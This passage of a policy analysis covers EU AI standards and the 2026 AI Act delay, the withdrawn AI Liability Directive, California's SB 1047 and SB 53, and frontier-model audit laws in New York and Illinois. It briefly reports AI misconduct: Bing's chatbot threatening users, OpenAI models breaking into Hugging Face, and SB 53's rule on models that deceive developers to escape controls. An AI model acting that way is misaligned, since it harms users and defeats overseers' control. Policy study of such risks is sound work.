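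These were ordinary recommendations again, and the Commission has followed them only in part. It has set up a secure reporting tool for people who work with AI providers, but it had not updated the threshold by April 2026. When enforcement began, the office's evaluation unit had 36 staff, Stan reported. The chairs also proposed regular reviews of the Code, for example every two years, which would put the first in July 2027. Under the third draft, an update would bind only the companies that signed it, so each company could again refuse the new terms.

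## EU technical standards and the 2026 delay of the AI Act

Several of the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems go back to the ethics guidelines that the Commission's expert group published in 2019, but the Act does not specify what companies must do to meet them. Article 15, for example, requires an "appropriate level of accuracy" but sets no acceptable error rate for a program that ranks job applicants and no method for measuring it. Companies may work this out for themselves, but legislators expected most of them to follow technical standards. JTC 21, the joint committee of the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, has been writing these since 2021. The standards are so late that the EU postponed the duties in 2026.

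### How JTC 21 works

JTC 21 has roughly 35 projects and more than 300 experts from over 20 member states, according to *“Simplifying” European AI Regulation* (Hacker, Kilian and Costas, 2025), a study for the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung. National standards bodies appoint the experts, who draft each standard in a working group and try to reach consensus. The draft then goes out for public comment, and the national bodies vote on it.

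The European Commission told the European Ombudsman that seven of its officials follow the committee as observers but do not vote or draft. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with the level of technical detail and with how the standards fitted together. The Commission also rejected using ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard on managing AI, as a short cut because its concept of risk differed from the Act's. Standards of that kind deal mainly with risks to an organisation's own goals, whereas the Act deals with risks to other people.

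Employers usually pay for the time their experts spend on standards, which may be years. The average European standard takes six years, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). Hacker and his co-authors report that start-ups, civil society groups and academics cannot afford to take part effectively, and that large companies, many of them American technology and consulting firms, dominate the committees.

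According to a March 2025 questionnaire cited by the Commission, however, civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independent experts make up more than half of JTC 21. The two claims could both be true, because a head count doesn't show who has time to write the drafts, and an "independent" expert may be a consultant with clients in industry. Outsiders can't check whom the experts work for, because the committee's online platform records only which national body appointed each one, and the Commission says it holds no official statistics on this.

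The EU funds four organisations to represent small businesses, consumers, environmental groups and trade unions in standard-setting. Their average annual grants range from €366,000 for the trade union organisation to €1.65 million for the small-business one, and must cover standards in every field, not only AI. The small-business organisation leads the working group on risk management and quality management standards, the consumer organisation has experts in all the groups, and the environmental organisation mostly just follows the work. A few other civil society organisations also take part, including 5Rights, which campaigns for children's rights online. Universities and AI safety groups have no funded representative of this kind.

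Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025 about secrecy in the development of EU AI standards. It wanted the Commission to publish meeting minutes and the experts' affiliations, and to make consultants name their clients. The Commission replied that drafts are not yet part of EU law and that releasing preparatory material would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which are private bodies. The Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November without finding maladministration (European Ombudsman, 2026), but two days later publicly asked the Commission to make the standards bodies more open (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

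Finished standards typically cost between €100 and €300 each, so a company that bought all 35 to find out which ones it needed would pay between €3,500 and €10,500. In March 2024 the EU's highest court ruled that harmonised standards form part of EU law and that the public must have access to them. Two international standards bodies, whose standards are often the basis for European ones, have since sued the Commission to protect their copyright.

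### Missed deadlines

The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for the standards in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. They missed that deadline and an extended one of August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an overview its research service updated in October 2026.

In the autumn of 2025, CEN and CENELEC took emergency measures. They postponed new projects unrelated to the Commission's request, according to the European trade unions' *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (ETUC, 2025). They also asked JTC 21 to set up a small group to finish six of the most delayed drafts, aiming to have the key standards ready by the end of 2026 (CEN-CENELEC, *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). Only experts who were already active could join. This probably saved time, but it also left the hardest drafting to fewer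 people and excluded researchers not yet involved.

EN 18286, on quality management, was the first standard to appear. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication in July 2026, although Parliament's research service dates it to October. The others were still in development that month. The Commission must review each standard before it has legal effect.

The Commission has not asked for any standards on general-purpose models and points companies to the Code of Practice instead. The delay therefore matters less to researchers who study catastrophic risk than to those who work on discrimination, privacy or product safety.

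### The Digital Omnibus on AI

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a bill to amend the AI Act. Under the proposal, the high-risk duties would have taken effect some months after the Commission confirmed that standards or other help were available, or on fixed dates at the latest. Parliament and the Council dropped the link to the standards and kept only the fixed dates.

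The negotiators' hardest dispute was over products that contain AI. Medical devices, toys, lifts and machinery already had their own safety laws, and the AI Act's requirements applied on top. Parliament wanted to move some or all of these products to a different list, so that the Commission would write AI requirements into each product's own law. According to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #101*, the centre-right in Parliament and the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, pushed for this, while his Social Democratic coalition partners opposed it.

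A note by the Council of the European Union records "near unanimous opposition" among governments. On 28 April 2026 the Council's negotiators offered Parliament six other concessions, including a narrower definition of a safety component and a way to switch off duplicate requirements. Parliament seemed about to accept them but refused, and the talks broke down. The note lists four options for the next meeting. The last, moving machinery alone, became part of the agreement of 7 May.

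Parliament approved the deal on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. The Council adopted it on 29 June, about a month before the high-risk duties would have started.

The duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, will now apply from 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than originally planned. Those for AI in regulated products will apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. The duties derived from the 2019 guidelines will therefore first bind companies more than eight years after the expert group wrote the guidelines. Both dates are fixed, so the duties will apply even if the standards are late again.

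Machinery no longer falls directly under the AI Act, but the Commission can add health and safety requirements for AI under the machinery law. For the other products, it can limit the Act's requirements where a product's own law protects people equally well. According to the text that the Council of the European Union published after Parliament's vote, AI that only assists users or improves performance no longer counts as a safety component, which will reduce the number of high-risk systems.

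The new law also changes several rules outside the high-risk category:

- Employers no longer have to ensure that staff know enough about AI, only to take measures that support their learning.
- Companies with fewer than 750 employees get some of the relief that the Act already gave to smaller firms, such as simpler documentation, as DLA Piper's *EU bodies reach provisional agreement on AI Act* (2026) explains.
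- The AI Office supervises most systems built on a general-purpose model from the same provider, though national authorities keep areas such as policing and finance.
- National governments have until August 2027 to set up regulatory sandboxes, where companies can test AI under supervision.

Not all the changes favour companies. They include a new ban on systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent, and they give companies less extra time to label AI-generated content than the Commission had proposed.

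### What researchers advised

Hacker and his co-authors supported a delay. They interviewed companies and civil society organisations in 15 sessions in September and October 2025, and held a workshop with 15 participants. Companies estimated that complying with a single standard takes at least 12 months. One large company said the change it most wanted was more time.

Companies have an interest in saying so, and the German AI Association, a trade body, supported the study and opened its networks to the researchers. The timetable is better evidence. In November 2025 the researchers expected the standards to be published in the EU's official journal in mid-2026 at the earliest, which would have left companies a few months at most. Small firms would have had to pay for expert legal opinions in the meantime. Hacker is also an unlikely ally for companies that want weaker rules, since in 2023 he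 criticised the Act's basic duties for general-purpose models as too weak.

Civil society organisations interviewed for the same study warned against reopening the Act at all. In a joint opinion in January 2026, the EU's data protection authorities also expressed concern about the delay and asked legislators to keep the original dates for some duties where possible. These objections were about people's rights during the extra months and did not rebut the main argument for a delay, which was that the standards would not be ready. But the Act never made its duties conditional on standards, and nobody published an estimate of how many people a postponement would leave without protection.

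The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo criticised the result from the opposite side, arguing in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the changes are "more cosmetic than real" because they mostly postpone the duties. Better standards would not resolve her objection, which is to the substance of the duties.

The table compares some of the Bertelsmann study's recommendations with the final law.

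| Recommendation | Final law | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Postpone the high-risk duties | Postponed to December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for products | Adopted |
| Apply the duties from August 2027 but enforce them only from August 2028 | No separate date for enforcement | Ignored |
| Leave AI in regulated products to each product's own law | Machinery only, with limits on duplicate duties elsewhere | Diluted |
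| Let developers of any AI system use sensitive personal data to detect bias | Allowed where strictly necessary, with safeguards | Adopted |
| Exempt purely administrative staff from the duty on AI literacy | No such exemption, but a weaker duty for all staff | Ignored |
| Require labels on AI-generated content from February 2026 | August 2026 for new systems, December 2026 for older ones | Ignored |

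The matches are poor evidence that the study influenced the law. The study's preface mentions the Commission's proposal, so the study came out too late to have prompted it, and the German technology association Bitkom had already called for a postponement, for example by 24 months. Legislators did not take up the study's more distinctive ideas, which were separate dates for application and enforcement and the alternative of a temporary reprieve for small firms only.

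### No impact assessment

The Commission did not carry out an impact assessment for the AI proposal, whose amendments it described as targeted and technical. Instead, it published a staff working document estimating the savings. It had some reason to hurry, since a full assessment could have taken most of the time left before August 2026. But "technical" is a poor description of a bill that postponed the Act's main duties by more than a year. The Commission also had alternatives to compare, including the two in the Bertelsmann study.

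In the spring of 2026, 35 organisations and researchers complained that debate on the bill had been confined to "Reality Checks", meetings with a small group mostly from industry. They wanted the AI Office to set up the Advisory Forum, the body through which the Act gives civil society a formal say. The call for members had closed in September 2025, but the forum still did not exist seven months later.

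### The AI Liability Directive

The EU dropped the AI Liability Directive altogether. The Commission had proposed it in September 2022 to help people sue over harm caused by AI. They normally have to prove that someone was at fault and that the fault caused the harm, which is hard if they cannot see how the system works. The directive would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. In some cases, courts would also have presumed that a company's fault had caused the system's harmful output, unless the company showed otherwise.

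Academics supported the idea. In 2019 an expert group, mostly of law professors, had advised the Commission to ease the burden of proof for victims of new technologies. In September 2024 Hacker wrote a study for Parliament's research service that recommended widening the proposal to cover general-purpose AI and other software. He also wanted to turn it into a regulation, which applies directly in every member state, so that national rules would not diverge.

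In February 2025 the Commission listed the directive for withdrawal, citing "no foreseeable agreement". Neither Parliament nor the Council had yet adopted a position, so the Commission was predicting deadlock rather than reporting failed negotiations. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, later told members of Parliament that a directive would have let each country apply the rules differently. Hacker had identified the same weakness five months before the withdrawal and proposed a remedy, but the Commission dropped the text instead of changing it.

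The law professor Andrea Bertolini replied in a July 2025 study for Parliament's legal affairs committee. He warned that national rules would diverge without a common EU law, and recommended strict liability for high-risk systems, under which a victim would not have to prove fault. His recommendation went further than the withdrawn proposal, so the scholars agreed that the EU should legislate but disagreed about how.

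Opponents of the proposed AI Liability Directive argued that the EU's revised Product Liability Directive made it unnecessary. The revised directive covers software, including AI, and applies to products sold from 9 December 2026. Victims don't have to prove fault, but they can claim only for certain kinds of damage, such as injury, damaged property and lost data. Someone wrongly denied a job or loan by an AI system will still have to rely on national law.

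## California: from a vetoed bill to SB 53

Outsiders often cannot tell who wanted a late change to an EU law. California publishes each version of a bill, with staff analyses that explain the changes and quote letters from supporters and opponents. With SB 53, the state's 2025 law on frontier models, legislators also set out to put an expert report into effect. Readers can therefore trace how particular recommendations entered the bill and how several were later removed.

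### SB 1047

Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, the forerunner of SB 53, in February 2024. Its three sponsors were Encode Justice, Economic Security California Action and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the lobbying affiliate of the Center for AI Safety. Sponsors in California often supply a bill's ideas or first draft, so this role gave the fund about as much access to the drafting of a law as a group linked to researchers could get. It also drew criticism of the centre's director, Dan Hendrycks, who had co-founded Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models. Critics said he stood to profit from a bill that required outside audits. He gave up his stake in July 2024.

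The bill would have limited what developers could do as well as what they could keep secret, according to *SB 53* (July 2025), a staff analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Before training a very large model, a company would have needed a safety protocol, protection against theft and the ability to shut the model down completely. Before release, it would have had to assess whether the model could cause critical harm, and it would have been barred from releasing the model if the risk of such harm was unreasonable. An outside auditor would have checked compliance. Operators of large computing clusters would have had to find out whether a customer intended to train such a model.

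If a model caused deaths, damage or an imminent threat to public safety, the developer could have faced a fine of up to 10% of the cost of the model's training compute, or 30% for a repeat offence. With the bill's cost threshold of $100 million, the maximum fines would have started at $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for a repeat.

Wiener softened the bill in August 2024, partly in response to a letter from Anthropic. He replaced a planned regulatory agency with a smaller Board of Frontier Models, dropped criminal penalties for false statements, and changed the standard for developers from "reasonable assurance" of safety to "reasonable care". The amended bill also no longer let the state sue over poor safety practices before they had caused harm or an imminent danger. Anthropic then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but OpenAI, Google and Meta still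 opposed it.

### The veto

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and that it took no account of whether people used a system in a high-risk setting. Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe, but he wanted better evidence and rejected a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities".

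He did not define the phrase, but it presumably meant a measured account of how quickly models were improving and what they would soon be able to do.

Newsom's objection about size is hard to reconcile with his decision a year later to sign SB 53, which covers only very large models and applies its main duties only to large companies. This suggests that he cared more about how much SB 1047 required of developers than about which developers it covered.

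### The working group

Newsom asked three people to write a report on how California should govern AI: Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; and Jennifer Tour Chayes, who heads Berkeley's computing college. They brought in 20 others, nearly all from the same three institutions. Two of the 20 were also drafting the EU's Code of Practice. Together, the group wrote *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025).

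The group took most of its account of AI's abilities and risks from the International AI Safety Report and did no experiments of its own. It added case studies from the history of other technologies. The tobacco and oil industries had known about the harm from their products and misled the public about it. Seat belts and building codes showed that rules could make a product safer without ruining its makers. The group published a draft in March 2025. Its 24 named reviewers included Yoshua Bengio and Arvind Narayanan, who disagree about how seriously to take catastrophic risk. More than 60 people and organisations sent comments, with academia, industry and civil society each accounting for at least a quarter. Some argued that the comparison with tobacco was unfair because AI companies already publish safety reports. The group kept the comparison but added that it was not accusing AI companies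 of the same motives.

The final version of 17 June also included newer evidence. OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on one test, and Anthropic had added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would help people make weapons.

Newsom had asked about AI's trajectory, but the group reported that experts disagreed over whether AI would advance slowly, rapidly or extremely rapidly, and that there was some evidence for each view. It responded by counting modelling, simulations and historical comparison as evidence, along with observed harm, which went against the strictest reading of the veto message. It pointed out that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict that one would do extensive damage.

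The report took no position on any bill, but several of its recommendations were specific enough for a drafter to use:

- Developers should disclose where their training data comes from, how they assess and reduce risks, how they secure their models, how they test them before release, and how people use them afterwards.
- Independent researchers who test models for risks should have a "safe harbor", meaning legal protection from the companies whose models they test.
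- Protection for whistleblowers could extend to serious risks that break no existing law.
- Developers should have to report harmful incidents, and users should be able to.
- Legislators should make thresholds easy to change, use training compute only as a first filter, and avoid general measures of company size.

The case for disclosure rested partly on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores major developers each year. In 2024 the developers averaged 31% for openness about how they reduce risks and 15% for openness about their models' effects on society. The group was relying on an index that its own lead writer, Bommasani, had helped create, although the scores came from reports the companies had submitted.

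### How much evidence to demand

Newsom was not alone in wanting more evidence. In 2024 Bommasani and 16 co-authors, including Li, had argued in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* that "highly committal" policies should require a high standard of evidence for the risks they address.

In February 2025, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell replied in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that such a standard could make the evidence harder to get. They gave several reasons why existing evidence is a poor guide. Companies choose what to reveal. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Researchers tend to study harms that are easy to measure. A good record can also be misleading if the danger is a rare disaster. The space shuttle *Challenger* flew nine successful missions before it was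 destroyed during its tenth launch.

Casper and colleagues base their main argument on a distinction between two kinds of rule. "Substantive" rules limit what developers may do with their systems. "Process" rules, which usually cost less, govern how developers go about their work. In food regulation, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a requirement for nutrition labels is a process rule. Uncertainty about a risk may be a reason to postpone a substantive rule, but Casper and colleagues argue that it is a reason to adopt a process rule, because the rule will produce information that legislators lack. They listed 15 process rules, including risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. By their count, as of February 2025 the EU had fully adopted nine of them and the United States had adopted one, by setting up a government AI institute.

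This distinction helps explain what was wrong with the veto. SB 1047's ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk and its requirement that developers be able to shut models down were substantive rules, and Newsom could reasonably have wanted better evidence before imposing them. But the bill also required audits and the publication of safety protocols. If the state knew too little about frontier models, that was a poor reason to reject requirements that would have given it more information.

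Casper and colleagues are less convincing when they compare calls for evidence with the tobacco industry's old tactics. They print quotations about tobacco, climate change and AI side by side and invite readers to guess which is which. The quotations sound alike, but tobacco companies exploited doubts that research had largely settled. Experts still disagree sincerely about many of the risks from AI, so asking for more evidence can be reasonable even when it sounds like the tobacco companies' delaying tactics.

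Casper and colleagues also complained that the 2024 article did not disclose five of its 17 authors' ties to companies. The five included Li, a co-founder of the start-up World Labs, and Percy Liang, a co-founder of Together AI. Both also worked on the California report, which likewise lists only their Stanford affiliations. Readers of a document meant to guide regulation should have been told about these ties. However, there is little sign that they affected the report's conclusions, since it called for more outside scrutiny of AI companies than the companies wanted.

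The two camps were closer than their papers' titles suggest. Casper and colleagues thank Bommasani for discussing the subject with them. By July 2025, Bommasani, Arora and colleagues were arguing in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (2025) that policy should help to generate evidence as well as follow it. Eight of that article's 20 authors had worked on the California report, including all three of the report's leaders. The two sides still disagree about how much evidence a more demanding law would need, and neither has given a figure.

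Both camps may expect too much of disclosure. A company can disclose only what it has learned from the tests it chose to run. For this reason, the working group called outside risk assessment "essential". If each company also picks its own tests and thresholds, the results will be hard to compare. Publishing them also has drawbacks, which Casper and colleagues hardly discuss. Business groups warned that a detailed description of how a company protects its models could help thieves. Disclosure can therefore supply some of the missing evidence, but how much depends on who sees the information and whether anyone independent checks it.

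### From the report to the bill

Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025 as a modest bill about whistleblowers and a public computing cluster, and the Senate passed it 37 to 0. On 8 July, three weeks after the working group published its final report, he added most of the disclosure rules.

The July bill clearly drew on the working group's report. Its opening findings name the group and repeat several of the report's sentences word for word, including a warning that "a significant information asymmetry can develop between those with privileged access to data" and everyone else. Both the bill's author and the committee's staff acknowledged the source. But findings impose no duties, and legislators followed the report less closely in the clauses that do.

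On 16 July the Assembly's privacy committee made the bill stricter. It added annual audits from 2030, a duty to publish the thresholds at which a company considers a model dangerous, and a 24-hour deadline for warning the authorities of an imminent threat to life. It also lowered the bill's definition of a catastrophe from more than 100 deaths or serious injuries to more than 50. Staff presented the audits as a way to carry out the working group's advice on outside assessment, but the group had mainly wanted outsiders to examine the models. The auditors would have checked whether a company was following its own safety protocol.

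Many of the additions did not last until September. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's second *SB 53* analysis (2025), prepared for a hearing on 11 September, describes the new text. The table compares the new text with the July text, including the committee's changes.

| The report's recommendation | July 2025 text | September 2025 text | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
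| Publish how the company assesses and reduces risks | A safety protocol "in specific detail" | A safety framework in more general terms | Adopted |
| Have third parties check companies' claims | Annual audits from 2030 | No audits, but companies must say how far they used outside evaluators | Diluted |
| Reveal how much access outside testers had and how independent they were | Both, plus any limits on what testers could say | Only the extent of their involvement | Diluted |
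| Protect independent testers from legal action | Nothing | Nothing | Ignored |
| Consider protecting contractors who report dangers | Protected | Not protected | Ignored |
| Oversee models that companies use internally | Companies publish their risk assessments | Companies send the state confidential summaries | Diluted |
| Require incident reports from developers and accept them from users | Both, to the Attorney General | Both, to the Office of Emergency Services | Adopted |
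| Avoid general measures of company size | Applies above $100 million in annual revenue | Main duties apply above $500 million | Ignored |
| Make thresholds and definitions easy to update | The Attorney General may change who is covered | The Department of Technology may only advise the legislature | Diluted |
| Disclose data sources and how people use models | Nothing | Nothing | Ignored |
| None on the size of fines | Up to $10 million | Up to $1 million | No recommendation |

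The recommendation to protect independent testers never reached the bill. The working group had argued that protection was needed because many companies' terms of service forbid safety research, so a researcher who finds a flaw risks losing access or being sued. More than 350 researchers and advocates had asked for such protection in an open letter in March 2024. The closest provision in the July text banned contracts that would stop a paid assessor from going to the authorities. It would not have helped unpaid academics, and legislators removed it in September along with the protection for contractors. As a result, SB 53 does not protect an outsider whom a company hires to attack its model and who finds something alarming.

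The July text set a maximum fine of $10 million, but only for a company that had repeatedly and knowingly endangered lives or created a catastrophic risk. For an accidental, harmless breach, such as a late report, the maximum was $10,000, and a first offender had 30 days to put things right. The September text has a single maximum of $1 million, and the amount depends on how serious the violation is. This change lowered the maximum for the worst conduct and raised it a hundredfold for the most trivial breaches, though a court is unlikely to impose anything near $1 million for a late report.

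The revenue test is easier to trace than most of the bill. Committee staff noted in July that Anthropic had mentioned $100 million in its proposal for a transparency law, published nine days before the hearing. They presented the test as an answer to the working group's warning against relying on compute alone. But in the same chapter of its report, the working group also advised against general tests of company size, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek as a small developer with an influential model. Staff did not record who suggested the later increase to $500 million. A frontier developer with $300 million in revenue now has to publish only basic facts about a new model, such as its release date, languages and intended uses, though it must still report serious incidents.

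### Whose requests succeeded

The second analysis lists the cuts made "to address opposition concerns" but doesn't match each one to an opponent. The July analysis quotes a long letter from the California Chamber of Commerce and other trade associations, so readers can compare their requests with the September text.

The changes closely match the associations' objections. The associations complained that the bill did not define a frontier model, and the September text does. They found "catastrophic risk" and "dangerous capabilities" confusingly similar, and legislators merged them. They thought a catastrophe should not include harm from a "scheme or course of conduct", and the new definition covers only a single incident. They asked legislators to exclude publicly available information and harms to which a model had not materially contributed, and legislators added both exclusions. Legislators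 also made concessions on three other provisions the associations objected to: the Attorney General's power to change the law's scope, the requirement to describe safety measures in detail, and a ban on false statements that made no allowance for intent.

The staff also acknowledged the opposition's role, so the trade associations' influence on SB 53 is at least as well documented as the working group's. The experts supplied most of the bill's structure, and industry then had a large influence on the scope of each part.

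The trade associations' letter concerned the text of 8 July, so it can't explain why the audits, which the committee added eight days later, were removed. Legislators also went further on contractors than the associations had asked. The associations had objected to calling contractors "employees" but suggested that a separate definition could protect both groups. The exclusion of public information is consistent with the report's advice to concentrate on dangers that AI adds to those already posed by tools such as search engines.

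The associations did not get everything they wanted, either. They asked for a law based on each model's risk, whatever the size of its developer, and quoted the report's warning about DeepSeek. Legislators instead responded to the general complaint about burdens by raising the size threshold fivefold. The associations also did not get more time to report incidents or a 60-day period to correct mistakes, and they still opposed the bill unless legislators amended it again.

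Others opposed it outright, including the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, the Consumer Technology Association and the Chamber of Progress. In July the Chamber of Progress had attacked a test based on $100 million in computing costs, but the bill's text that month contained no such test.

The list of supporters was much longer, with more than 50 entries, though Encode appears three times under slightly different names. It included unions, parents' groups, the University of California, and research groups such as Redwood Research and Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI. Encode and Economic Security California Action sponsored the bill again, with the Secure AI Project replacing the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm. The centre is not on the list of supporters, but both staff analyses still quote its statement on the risk of extinction and a textbook by Hendrycks. Staff warned that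 the latest amendments had appeared only the week before and that groups might not have had time to update their positions.

Anthropic was the only frontier developer on the list. It wrote that the bill would legally require practices that the company and its competitors already followed. That fairly describes most of the September text, which helps explain why a developer could support the bill and why researchers might have hoped for more. Anthropic argued that without a law, companies might cut back on safety and disclosure as competition grew.

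Many of the provisions that were cut would have produced new evidence. Audits would have created an independent record of whether companies kept their promises. Published assessments of internal use would have given outsiders information about models that no customer had seen. Legislators also dropped the July text's requirement that a company tell the state when a model first crossed one of the company's own danger thresholds, which would have given officials early warning. Bommasani and Casper had both argued for laws that produce evidence, so these were some of the measures that the two sides in the academic dispute could most easily have agreed on.

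### The first year

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047, and it took effect in January 2026. By 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish its first anonymized summary of incident reports, the Attorney General must do the same for whistleblower reports, and the Department of Technology must advise on whether the law's definitions need changing. Until then, outsiders will have little information about the law's results, because the reports are exempt from California's public records law.

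The most visible result so far is that large developers have published safety frameworks. These are weak evidence of the law's effect, since most of the same companies had already published something similar voluntarily. But a company can now be fined for ignoring its own framework.

An early dispute showed how hard it may be to establish that a company has followed its own framework. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group that had supported the bill, accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. The group said OpenAI's framework required extra safeguards for a model with such strong hacking abilities. OpenAI replied that it had complied, because the safeguards were meant for models that could also act on their own for long periods, but it conceded that the wording was ambiguous. The July text would have required auditors, starting in 2030,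 to report any part of a company's protocol that was too unclear to tell whether the company had followed it. Under the law as it stands, the Attorney General has to decide whether an unclear promise is worth a lawsuit. Illinois has since required audits, starting in 2028.

Because SB 53 adopted a narrower definition of an incident, it might not have required OpenAI to tell California when its models broke into Hugging Face in 2026. The July text covered any loss of control over a model that caused death, injury or loss of property, which might have included the cost of a break-in. The September text covers loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. A company must also report a model that deceives it to escape its controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and clearly increases the risk of a catastrophe.

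The working group recommended starting with a narrow definition of an incident, so that trivial reports would not overwhelm officials. But it also recommended that the agency in charge review the definition regularly, and suggested giving the agency the power to widen the definition as it learned more. SB 53 does not give the Office of Emergency Services that power. The Department of Technology's annual advice concerns which models and developers the law covers, so broadening the definition would require a new bill.

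## Independent audits in New York and Illinois

New York's legislature dropped the audit requirement from its bill on frontier models, and California's legislators later removed one from SB 53 shortly before passing it. Illinois kept its requirement, and its law of July 2026 is the first US state law to require large AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year.

### The research case

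*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that disclosure alone cannot give outsiders good reason to trust an AI company. Companies have legitimate reasons to keep some safety and security details secret, and most readers could not interpret the rest. A company reporting on itself can also soften or withhold bad results. In other industries, auditors examine confidential records and publish conclusions that outsiders can rely on.

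They define an audit as both verifying what a company says about safety and security and judging its systems and practices against outside standards. The auditor needs to interview staff and see non-public material, such as model internals and governance records. The audit should cover the whole company, including models it uses only internally.

They propose four levels of assurance. At the first, which matches the best current practice, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company. At the second, the auditor sees more information and relies less on the company's word. At the fourth, the auditor could rule out serious deception by the company. They recommend that all frontier developers meet the first level and that the leading ones soon meet the second. The third and fourth levels are not yet feasible.

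Brundage and colleagues also worry that audits could become a "checkbox exercise", particularly if companies can shop for a lenient auditor. They want waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors, and an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

The paper has 48 authors, not all of whom endorse every claim. They include Rishi Bommasani and Stephen Casper, who had disagreed about how much evidence regulation needs. Some authors work for organisations that might carry out the audits, such as METR and Brundage's employer, AVERI, so they have an interest in demand for audits. The paper came out in January 2026, too late to influence New York's bill.

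### The audits that New York dropped

Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes sponsored the RAISE Act. An early version required "annual independent audits", according to a summary by the bill tracker LegiPlex. The text that the legislature passed in June 2025, reproduced in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), contains no such requirement. Its mention of a third party may be left over from one, because a company's safety protocol had to enable "the large developer or third party" to comply with the act, but the act placed no requirements on third parties.

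New York legislators took the audits out of the bill months before Governor Kathy Hochul proposed any changes, though it is unclear who asked them to. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) attributes the removal to the amendments Hochul signed in March 2026, but the law firm seems to have compared those amendments with an early draft. The recommendation counts as ignored in New York.

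The text that passed was still stricter than California's law. It barred companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. It also required them to keep records of their safety tests detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, although they did not have to hand the records over.

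### Hochul's rewrite

Hochul waited until December to respond. She then crossed out the whole bill and proposed replacing it with a near copy of SB 53, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill*. Two people who had seen her proposal described it anonymously to Issie Lapowsky for *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act ...*, and one summed up her message as "Take it or leave it." The sponsors could agree to a chapter amendment or risk a veto when her deadline expired on 20 December.

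The two sides seemed to have reached a stalemate, but legislative leaders then won some concessions. Hochul signed the original bill on 19 December on condition that the legislature amend it, and she signed the amendments on 27 March 2026.

| Subject | Passed in June 2025 | Hochul's proposal, December 2025 | Amendments signed in March 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Banned | No ban | No ban |
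| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life |
| Companies with the main duties | Over $100 million spent on training compute | Over $500 million in annual revenue | Over $500 million in annual revenue |
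| Smaller models trained with a frontier model's help | Covered if the compute cost over $5 million | No special rule | No special rule |
| Annual audit | None | None | None |

The ban on unsafe releases counts as reversed because it became law in December and a later act removed it. Under its terms, the original act took effect 90 days after it became law, so the ban was probably formally in force for about a week in March, although everyone involved in the deal already knew it would be removed.

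Some of the legislators' gains were in the wording. Companies must explain in "detail" how they "handle" risks, not how they "approach" them, according to City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025). The largest gain may be a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which will collect incident reports and charge large developers for its costs. Cooley notes that the office can make rules and consider "additional reporting or publication requirements", which no California agency can do under SB 53. New York could therefore tighten its disclosure rules without a new bill. It is less clear whether the office could order audits.

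### Money and the RAISE Act

AI companies and start-ups had been urging New York to follow SB 53 more closely, Axios reported, and Hochul's proposal did so. The American Innovators Network, a start-up coalition backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, had spent more than $300,000 that year opposing AI regulation in the state. But Hochul's proposal followed SB 53 more closely than the state's technology lobby, Tech:NYC, had asked. According to Lapowsky's sources, Tech:NYC preferred some of the RAISE Act's language to California's.

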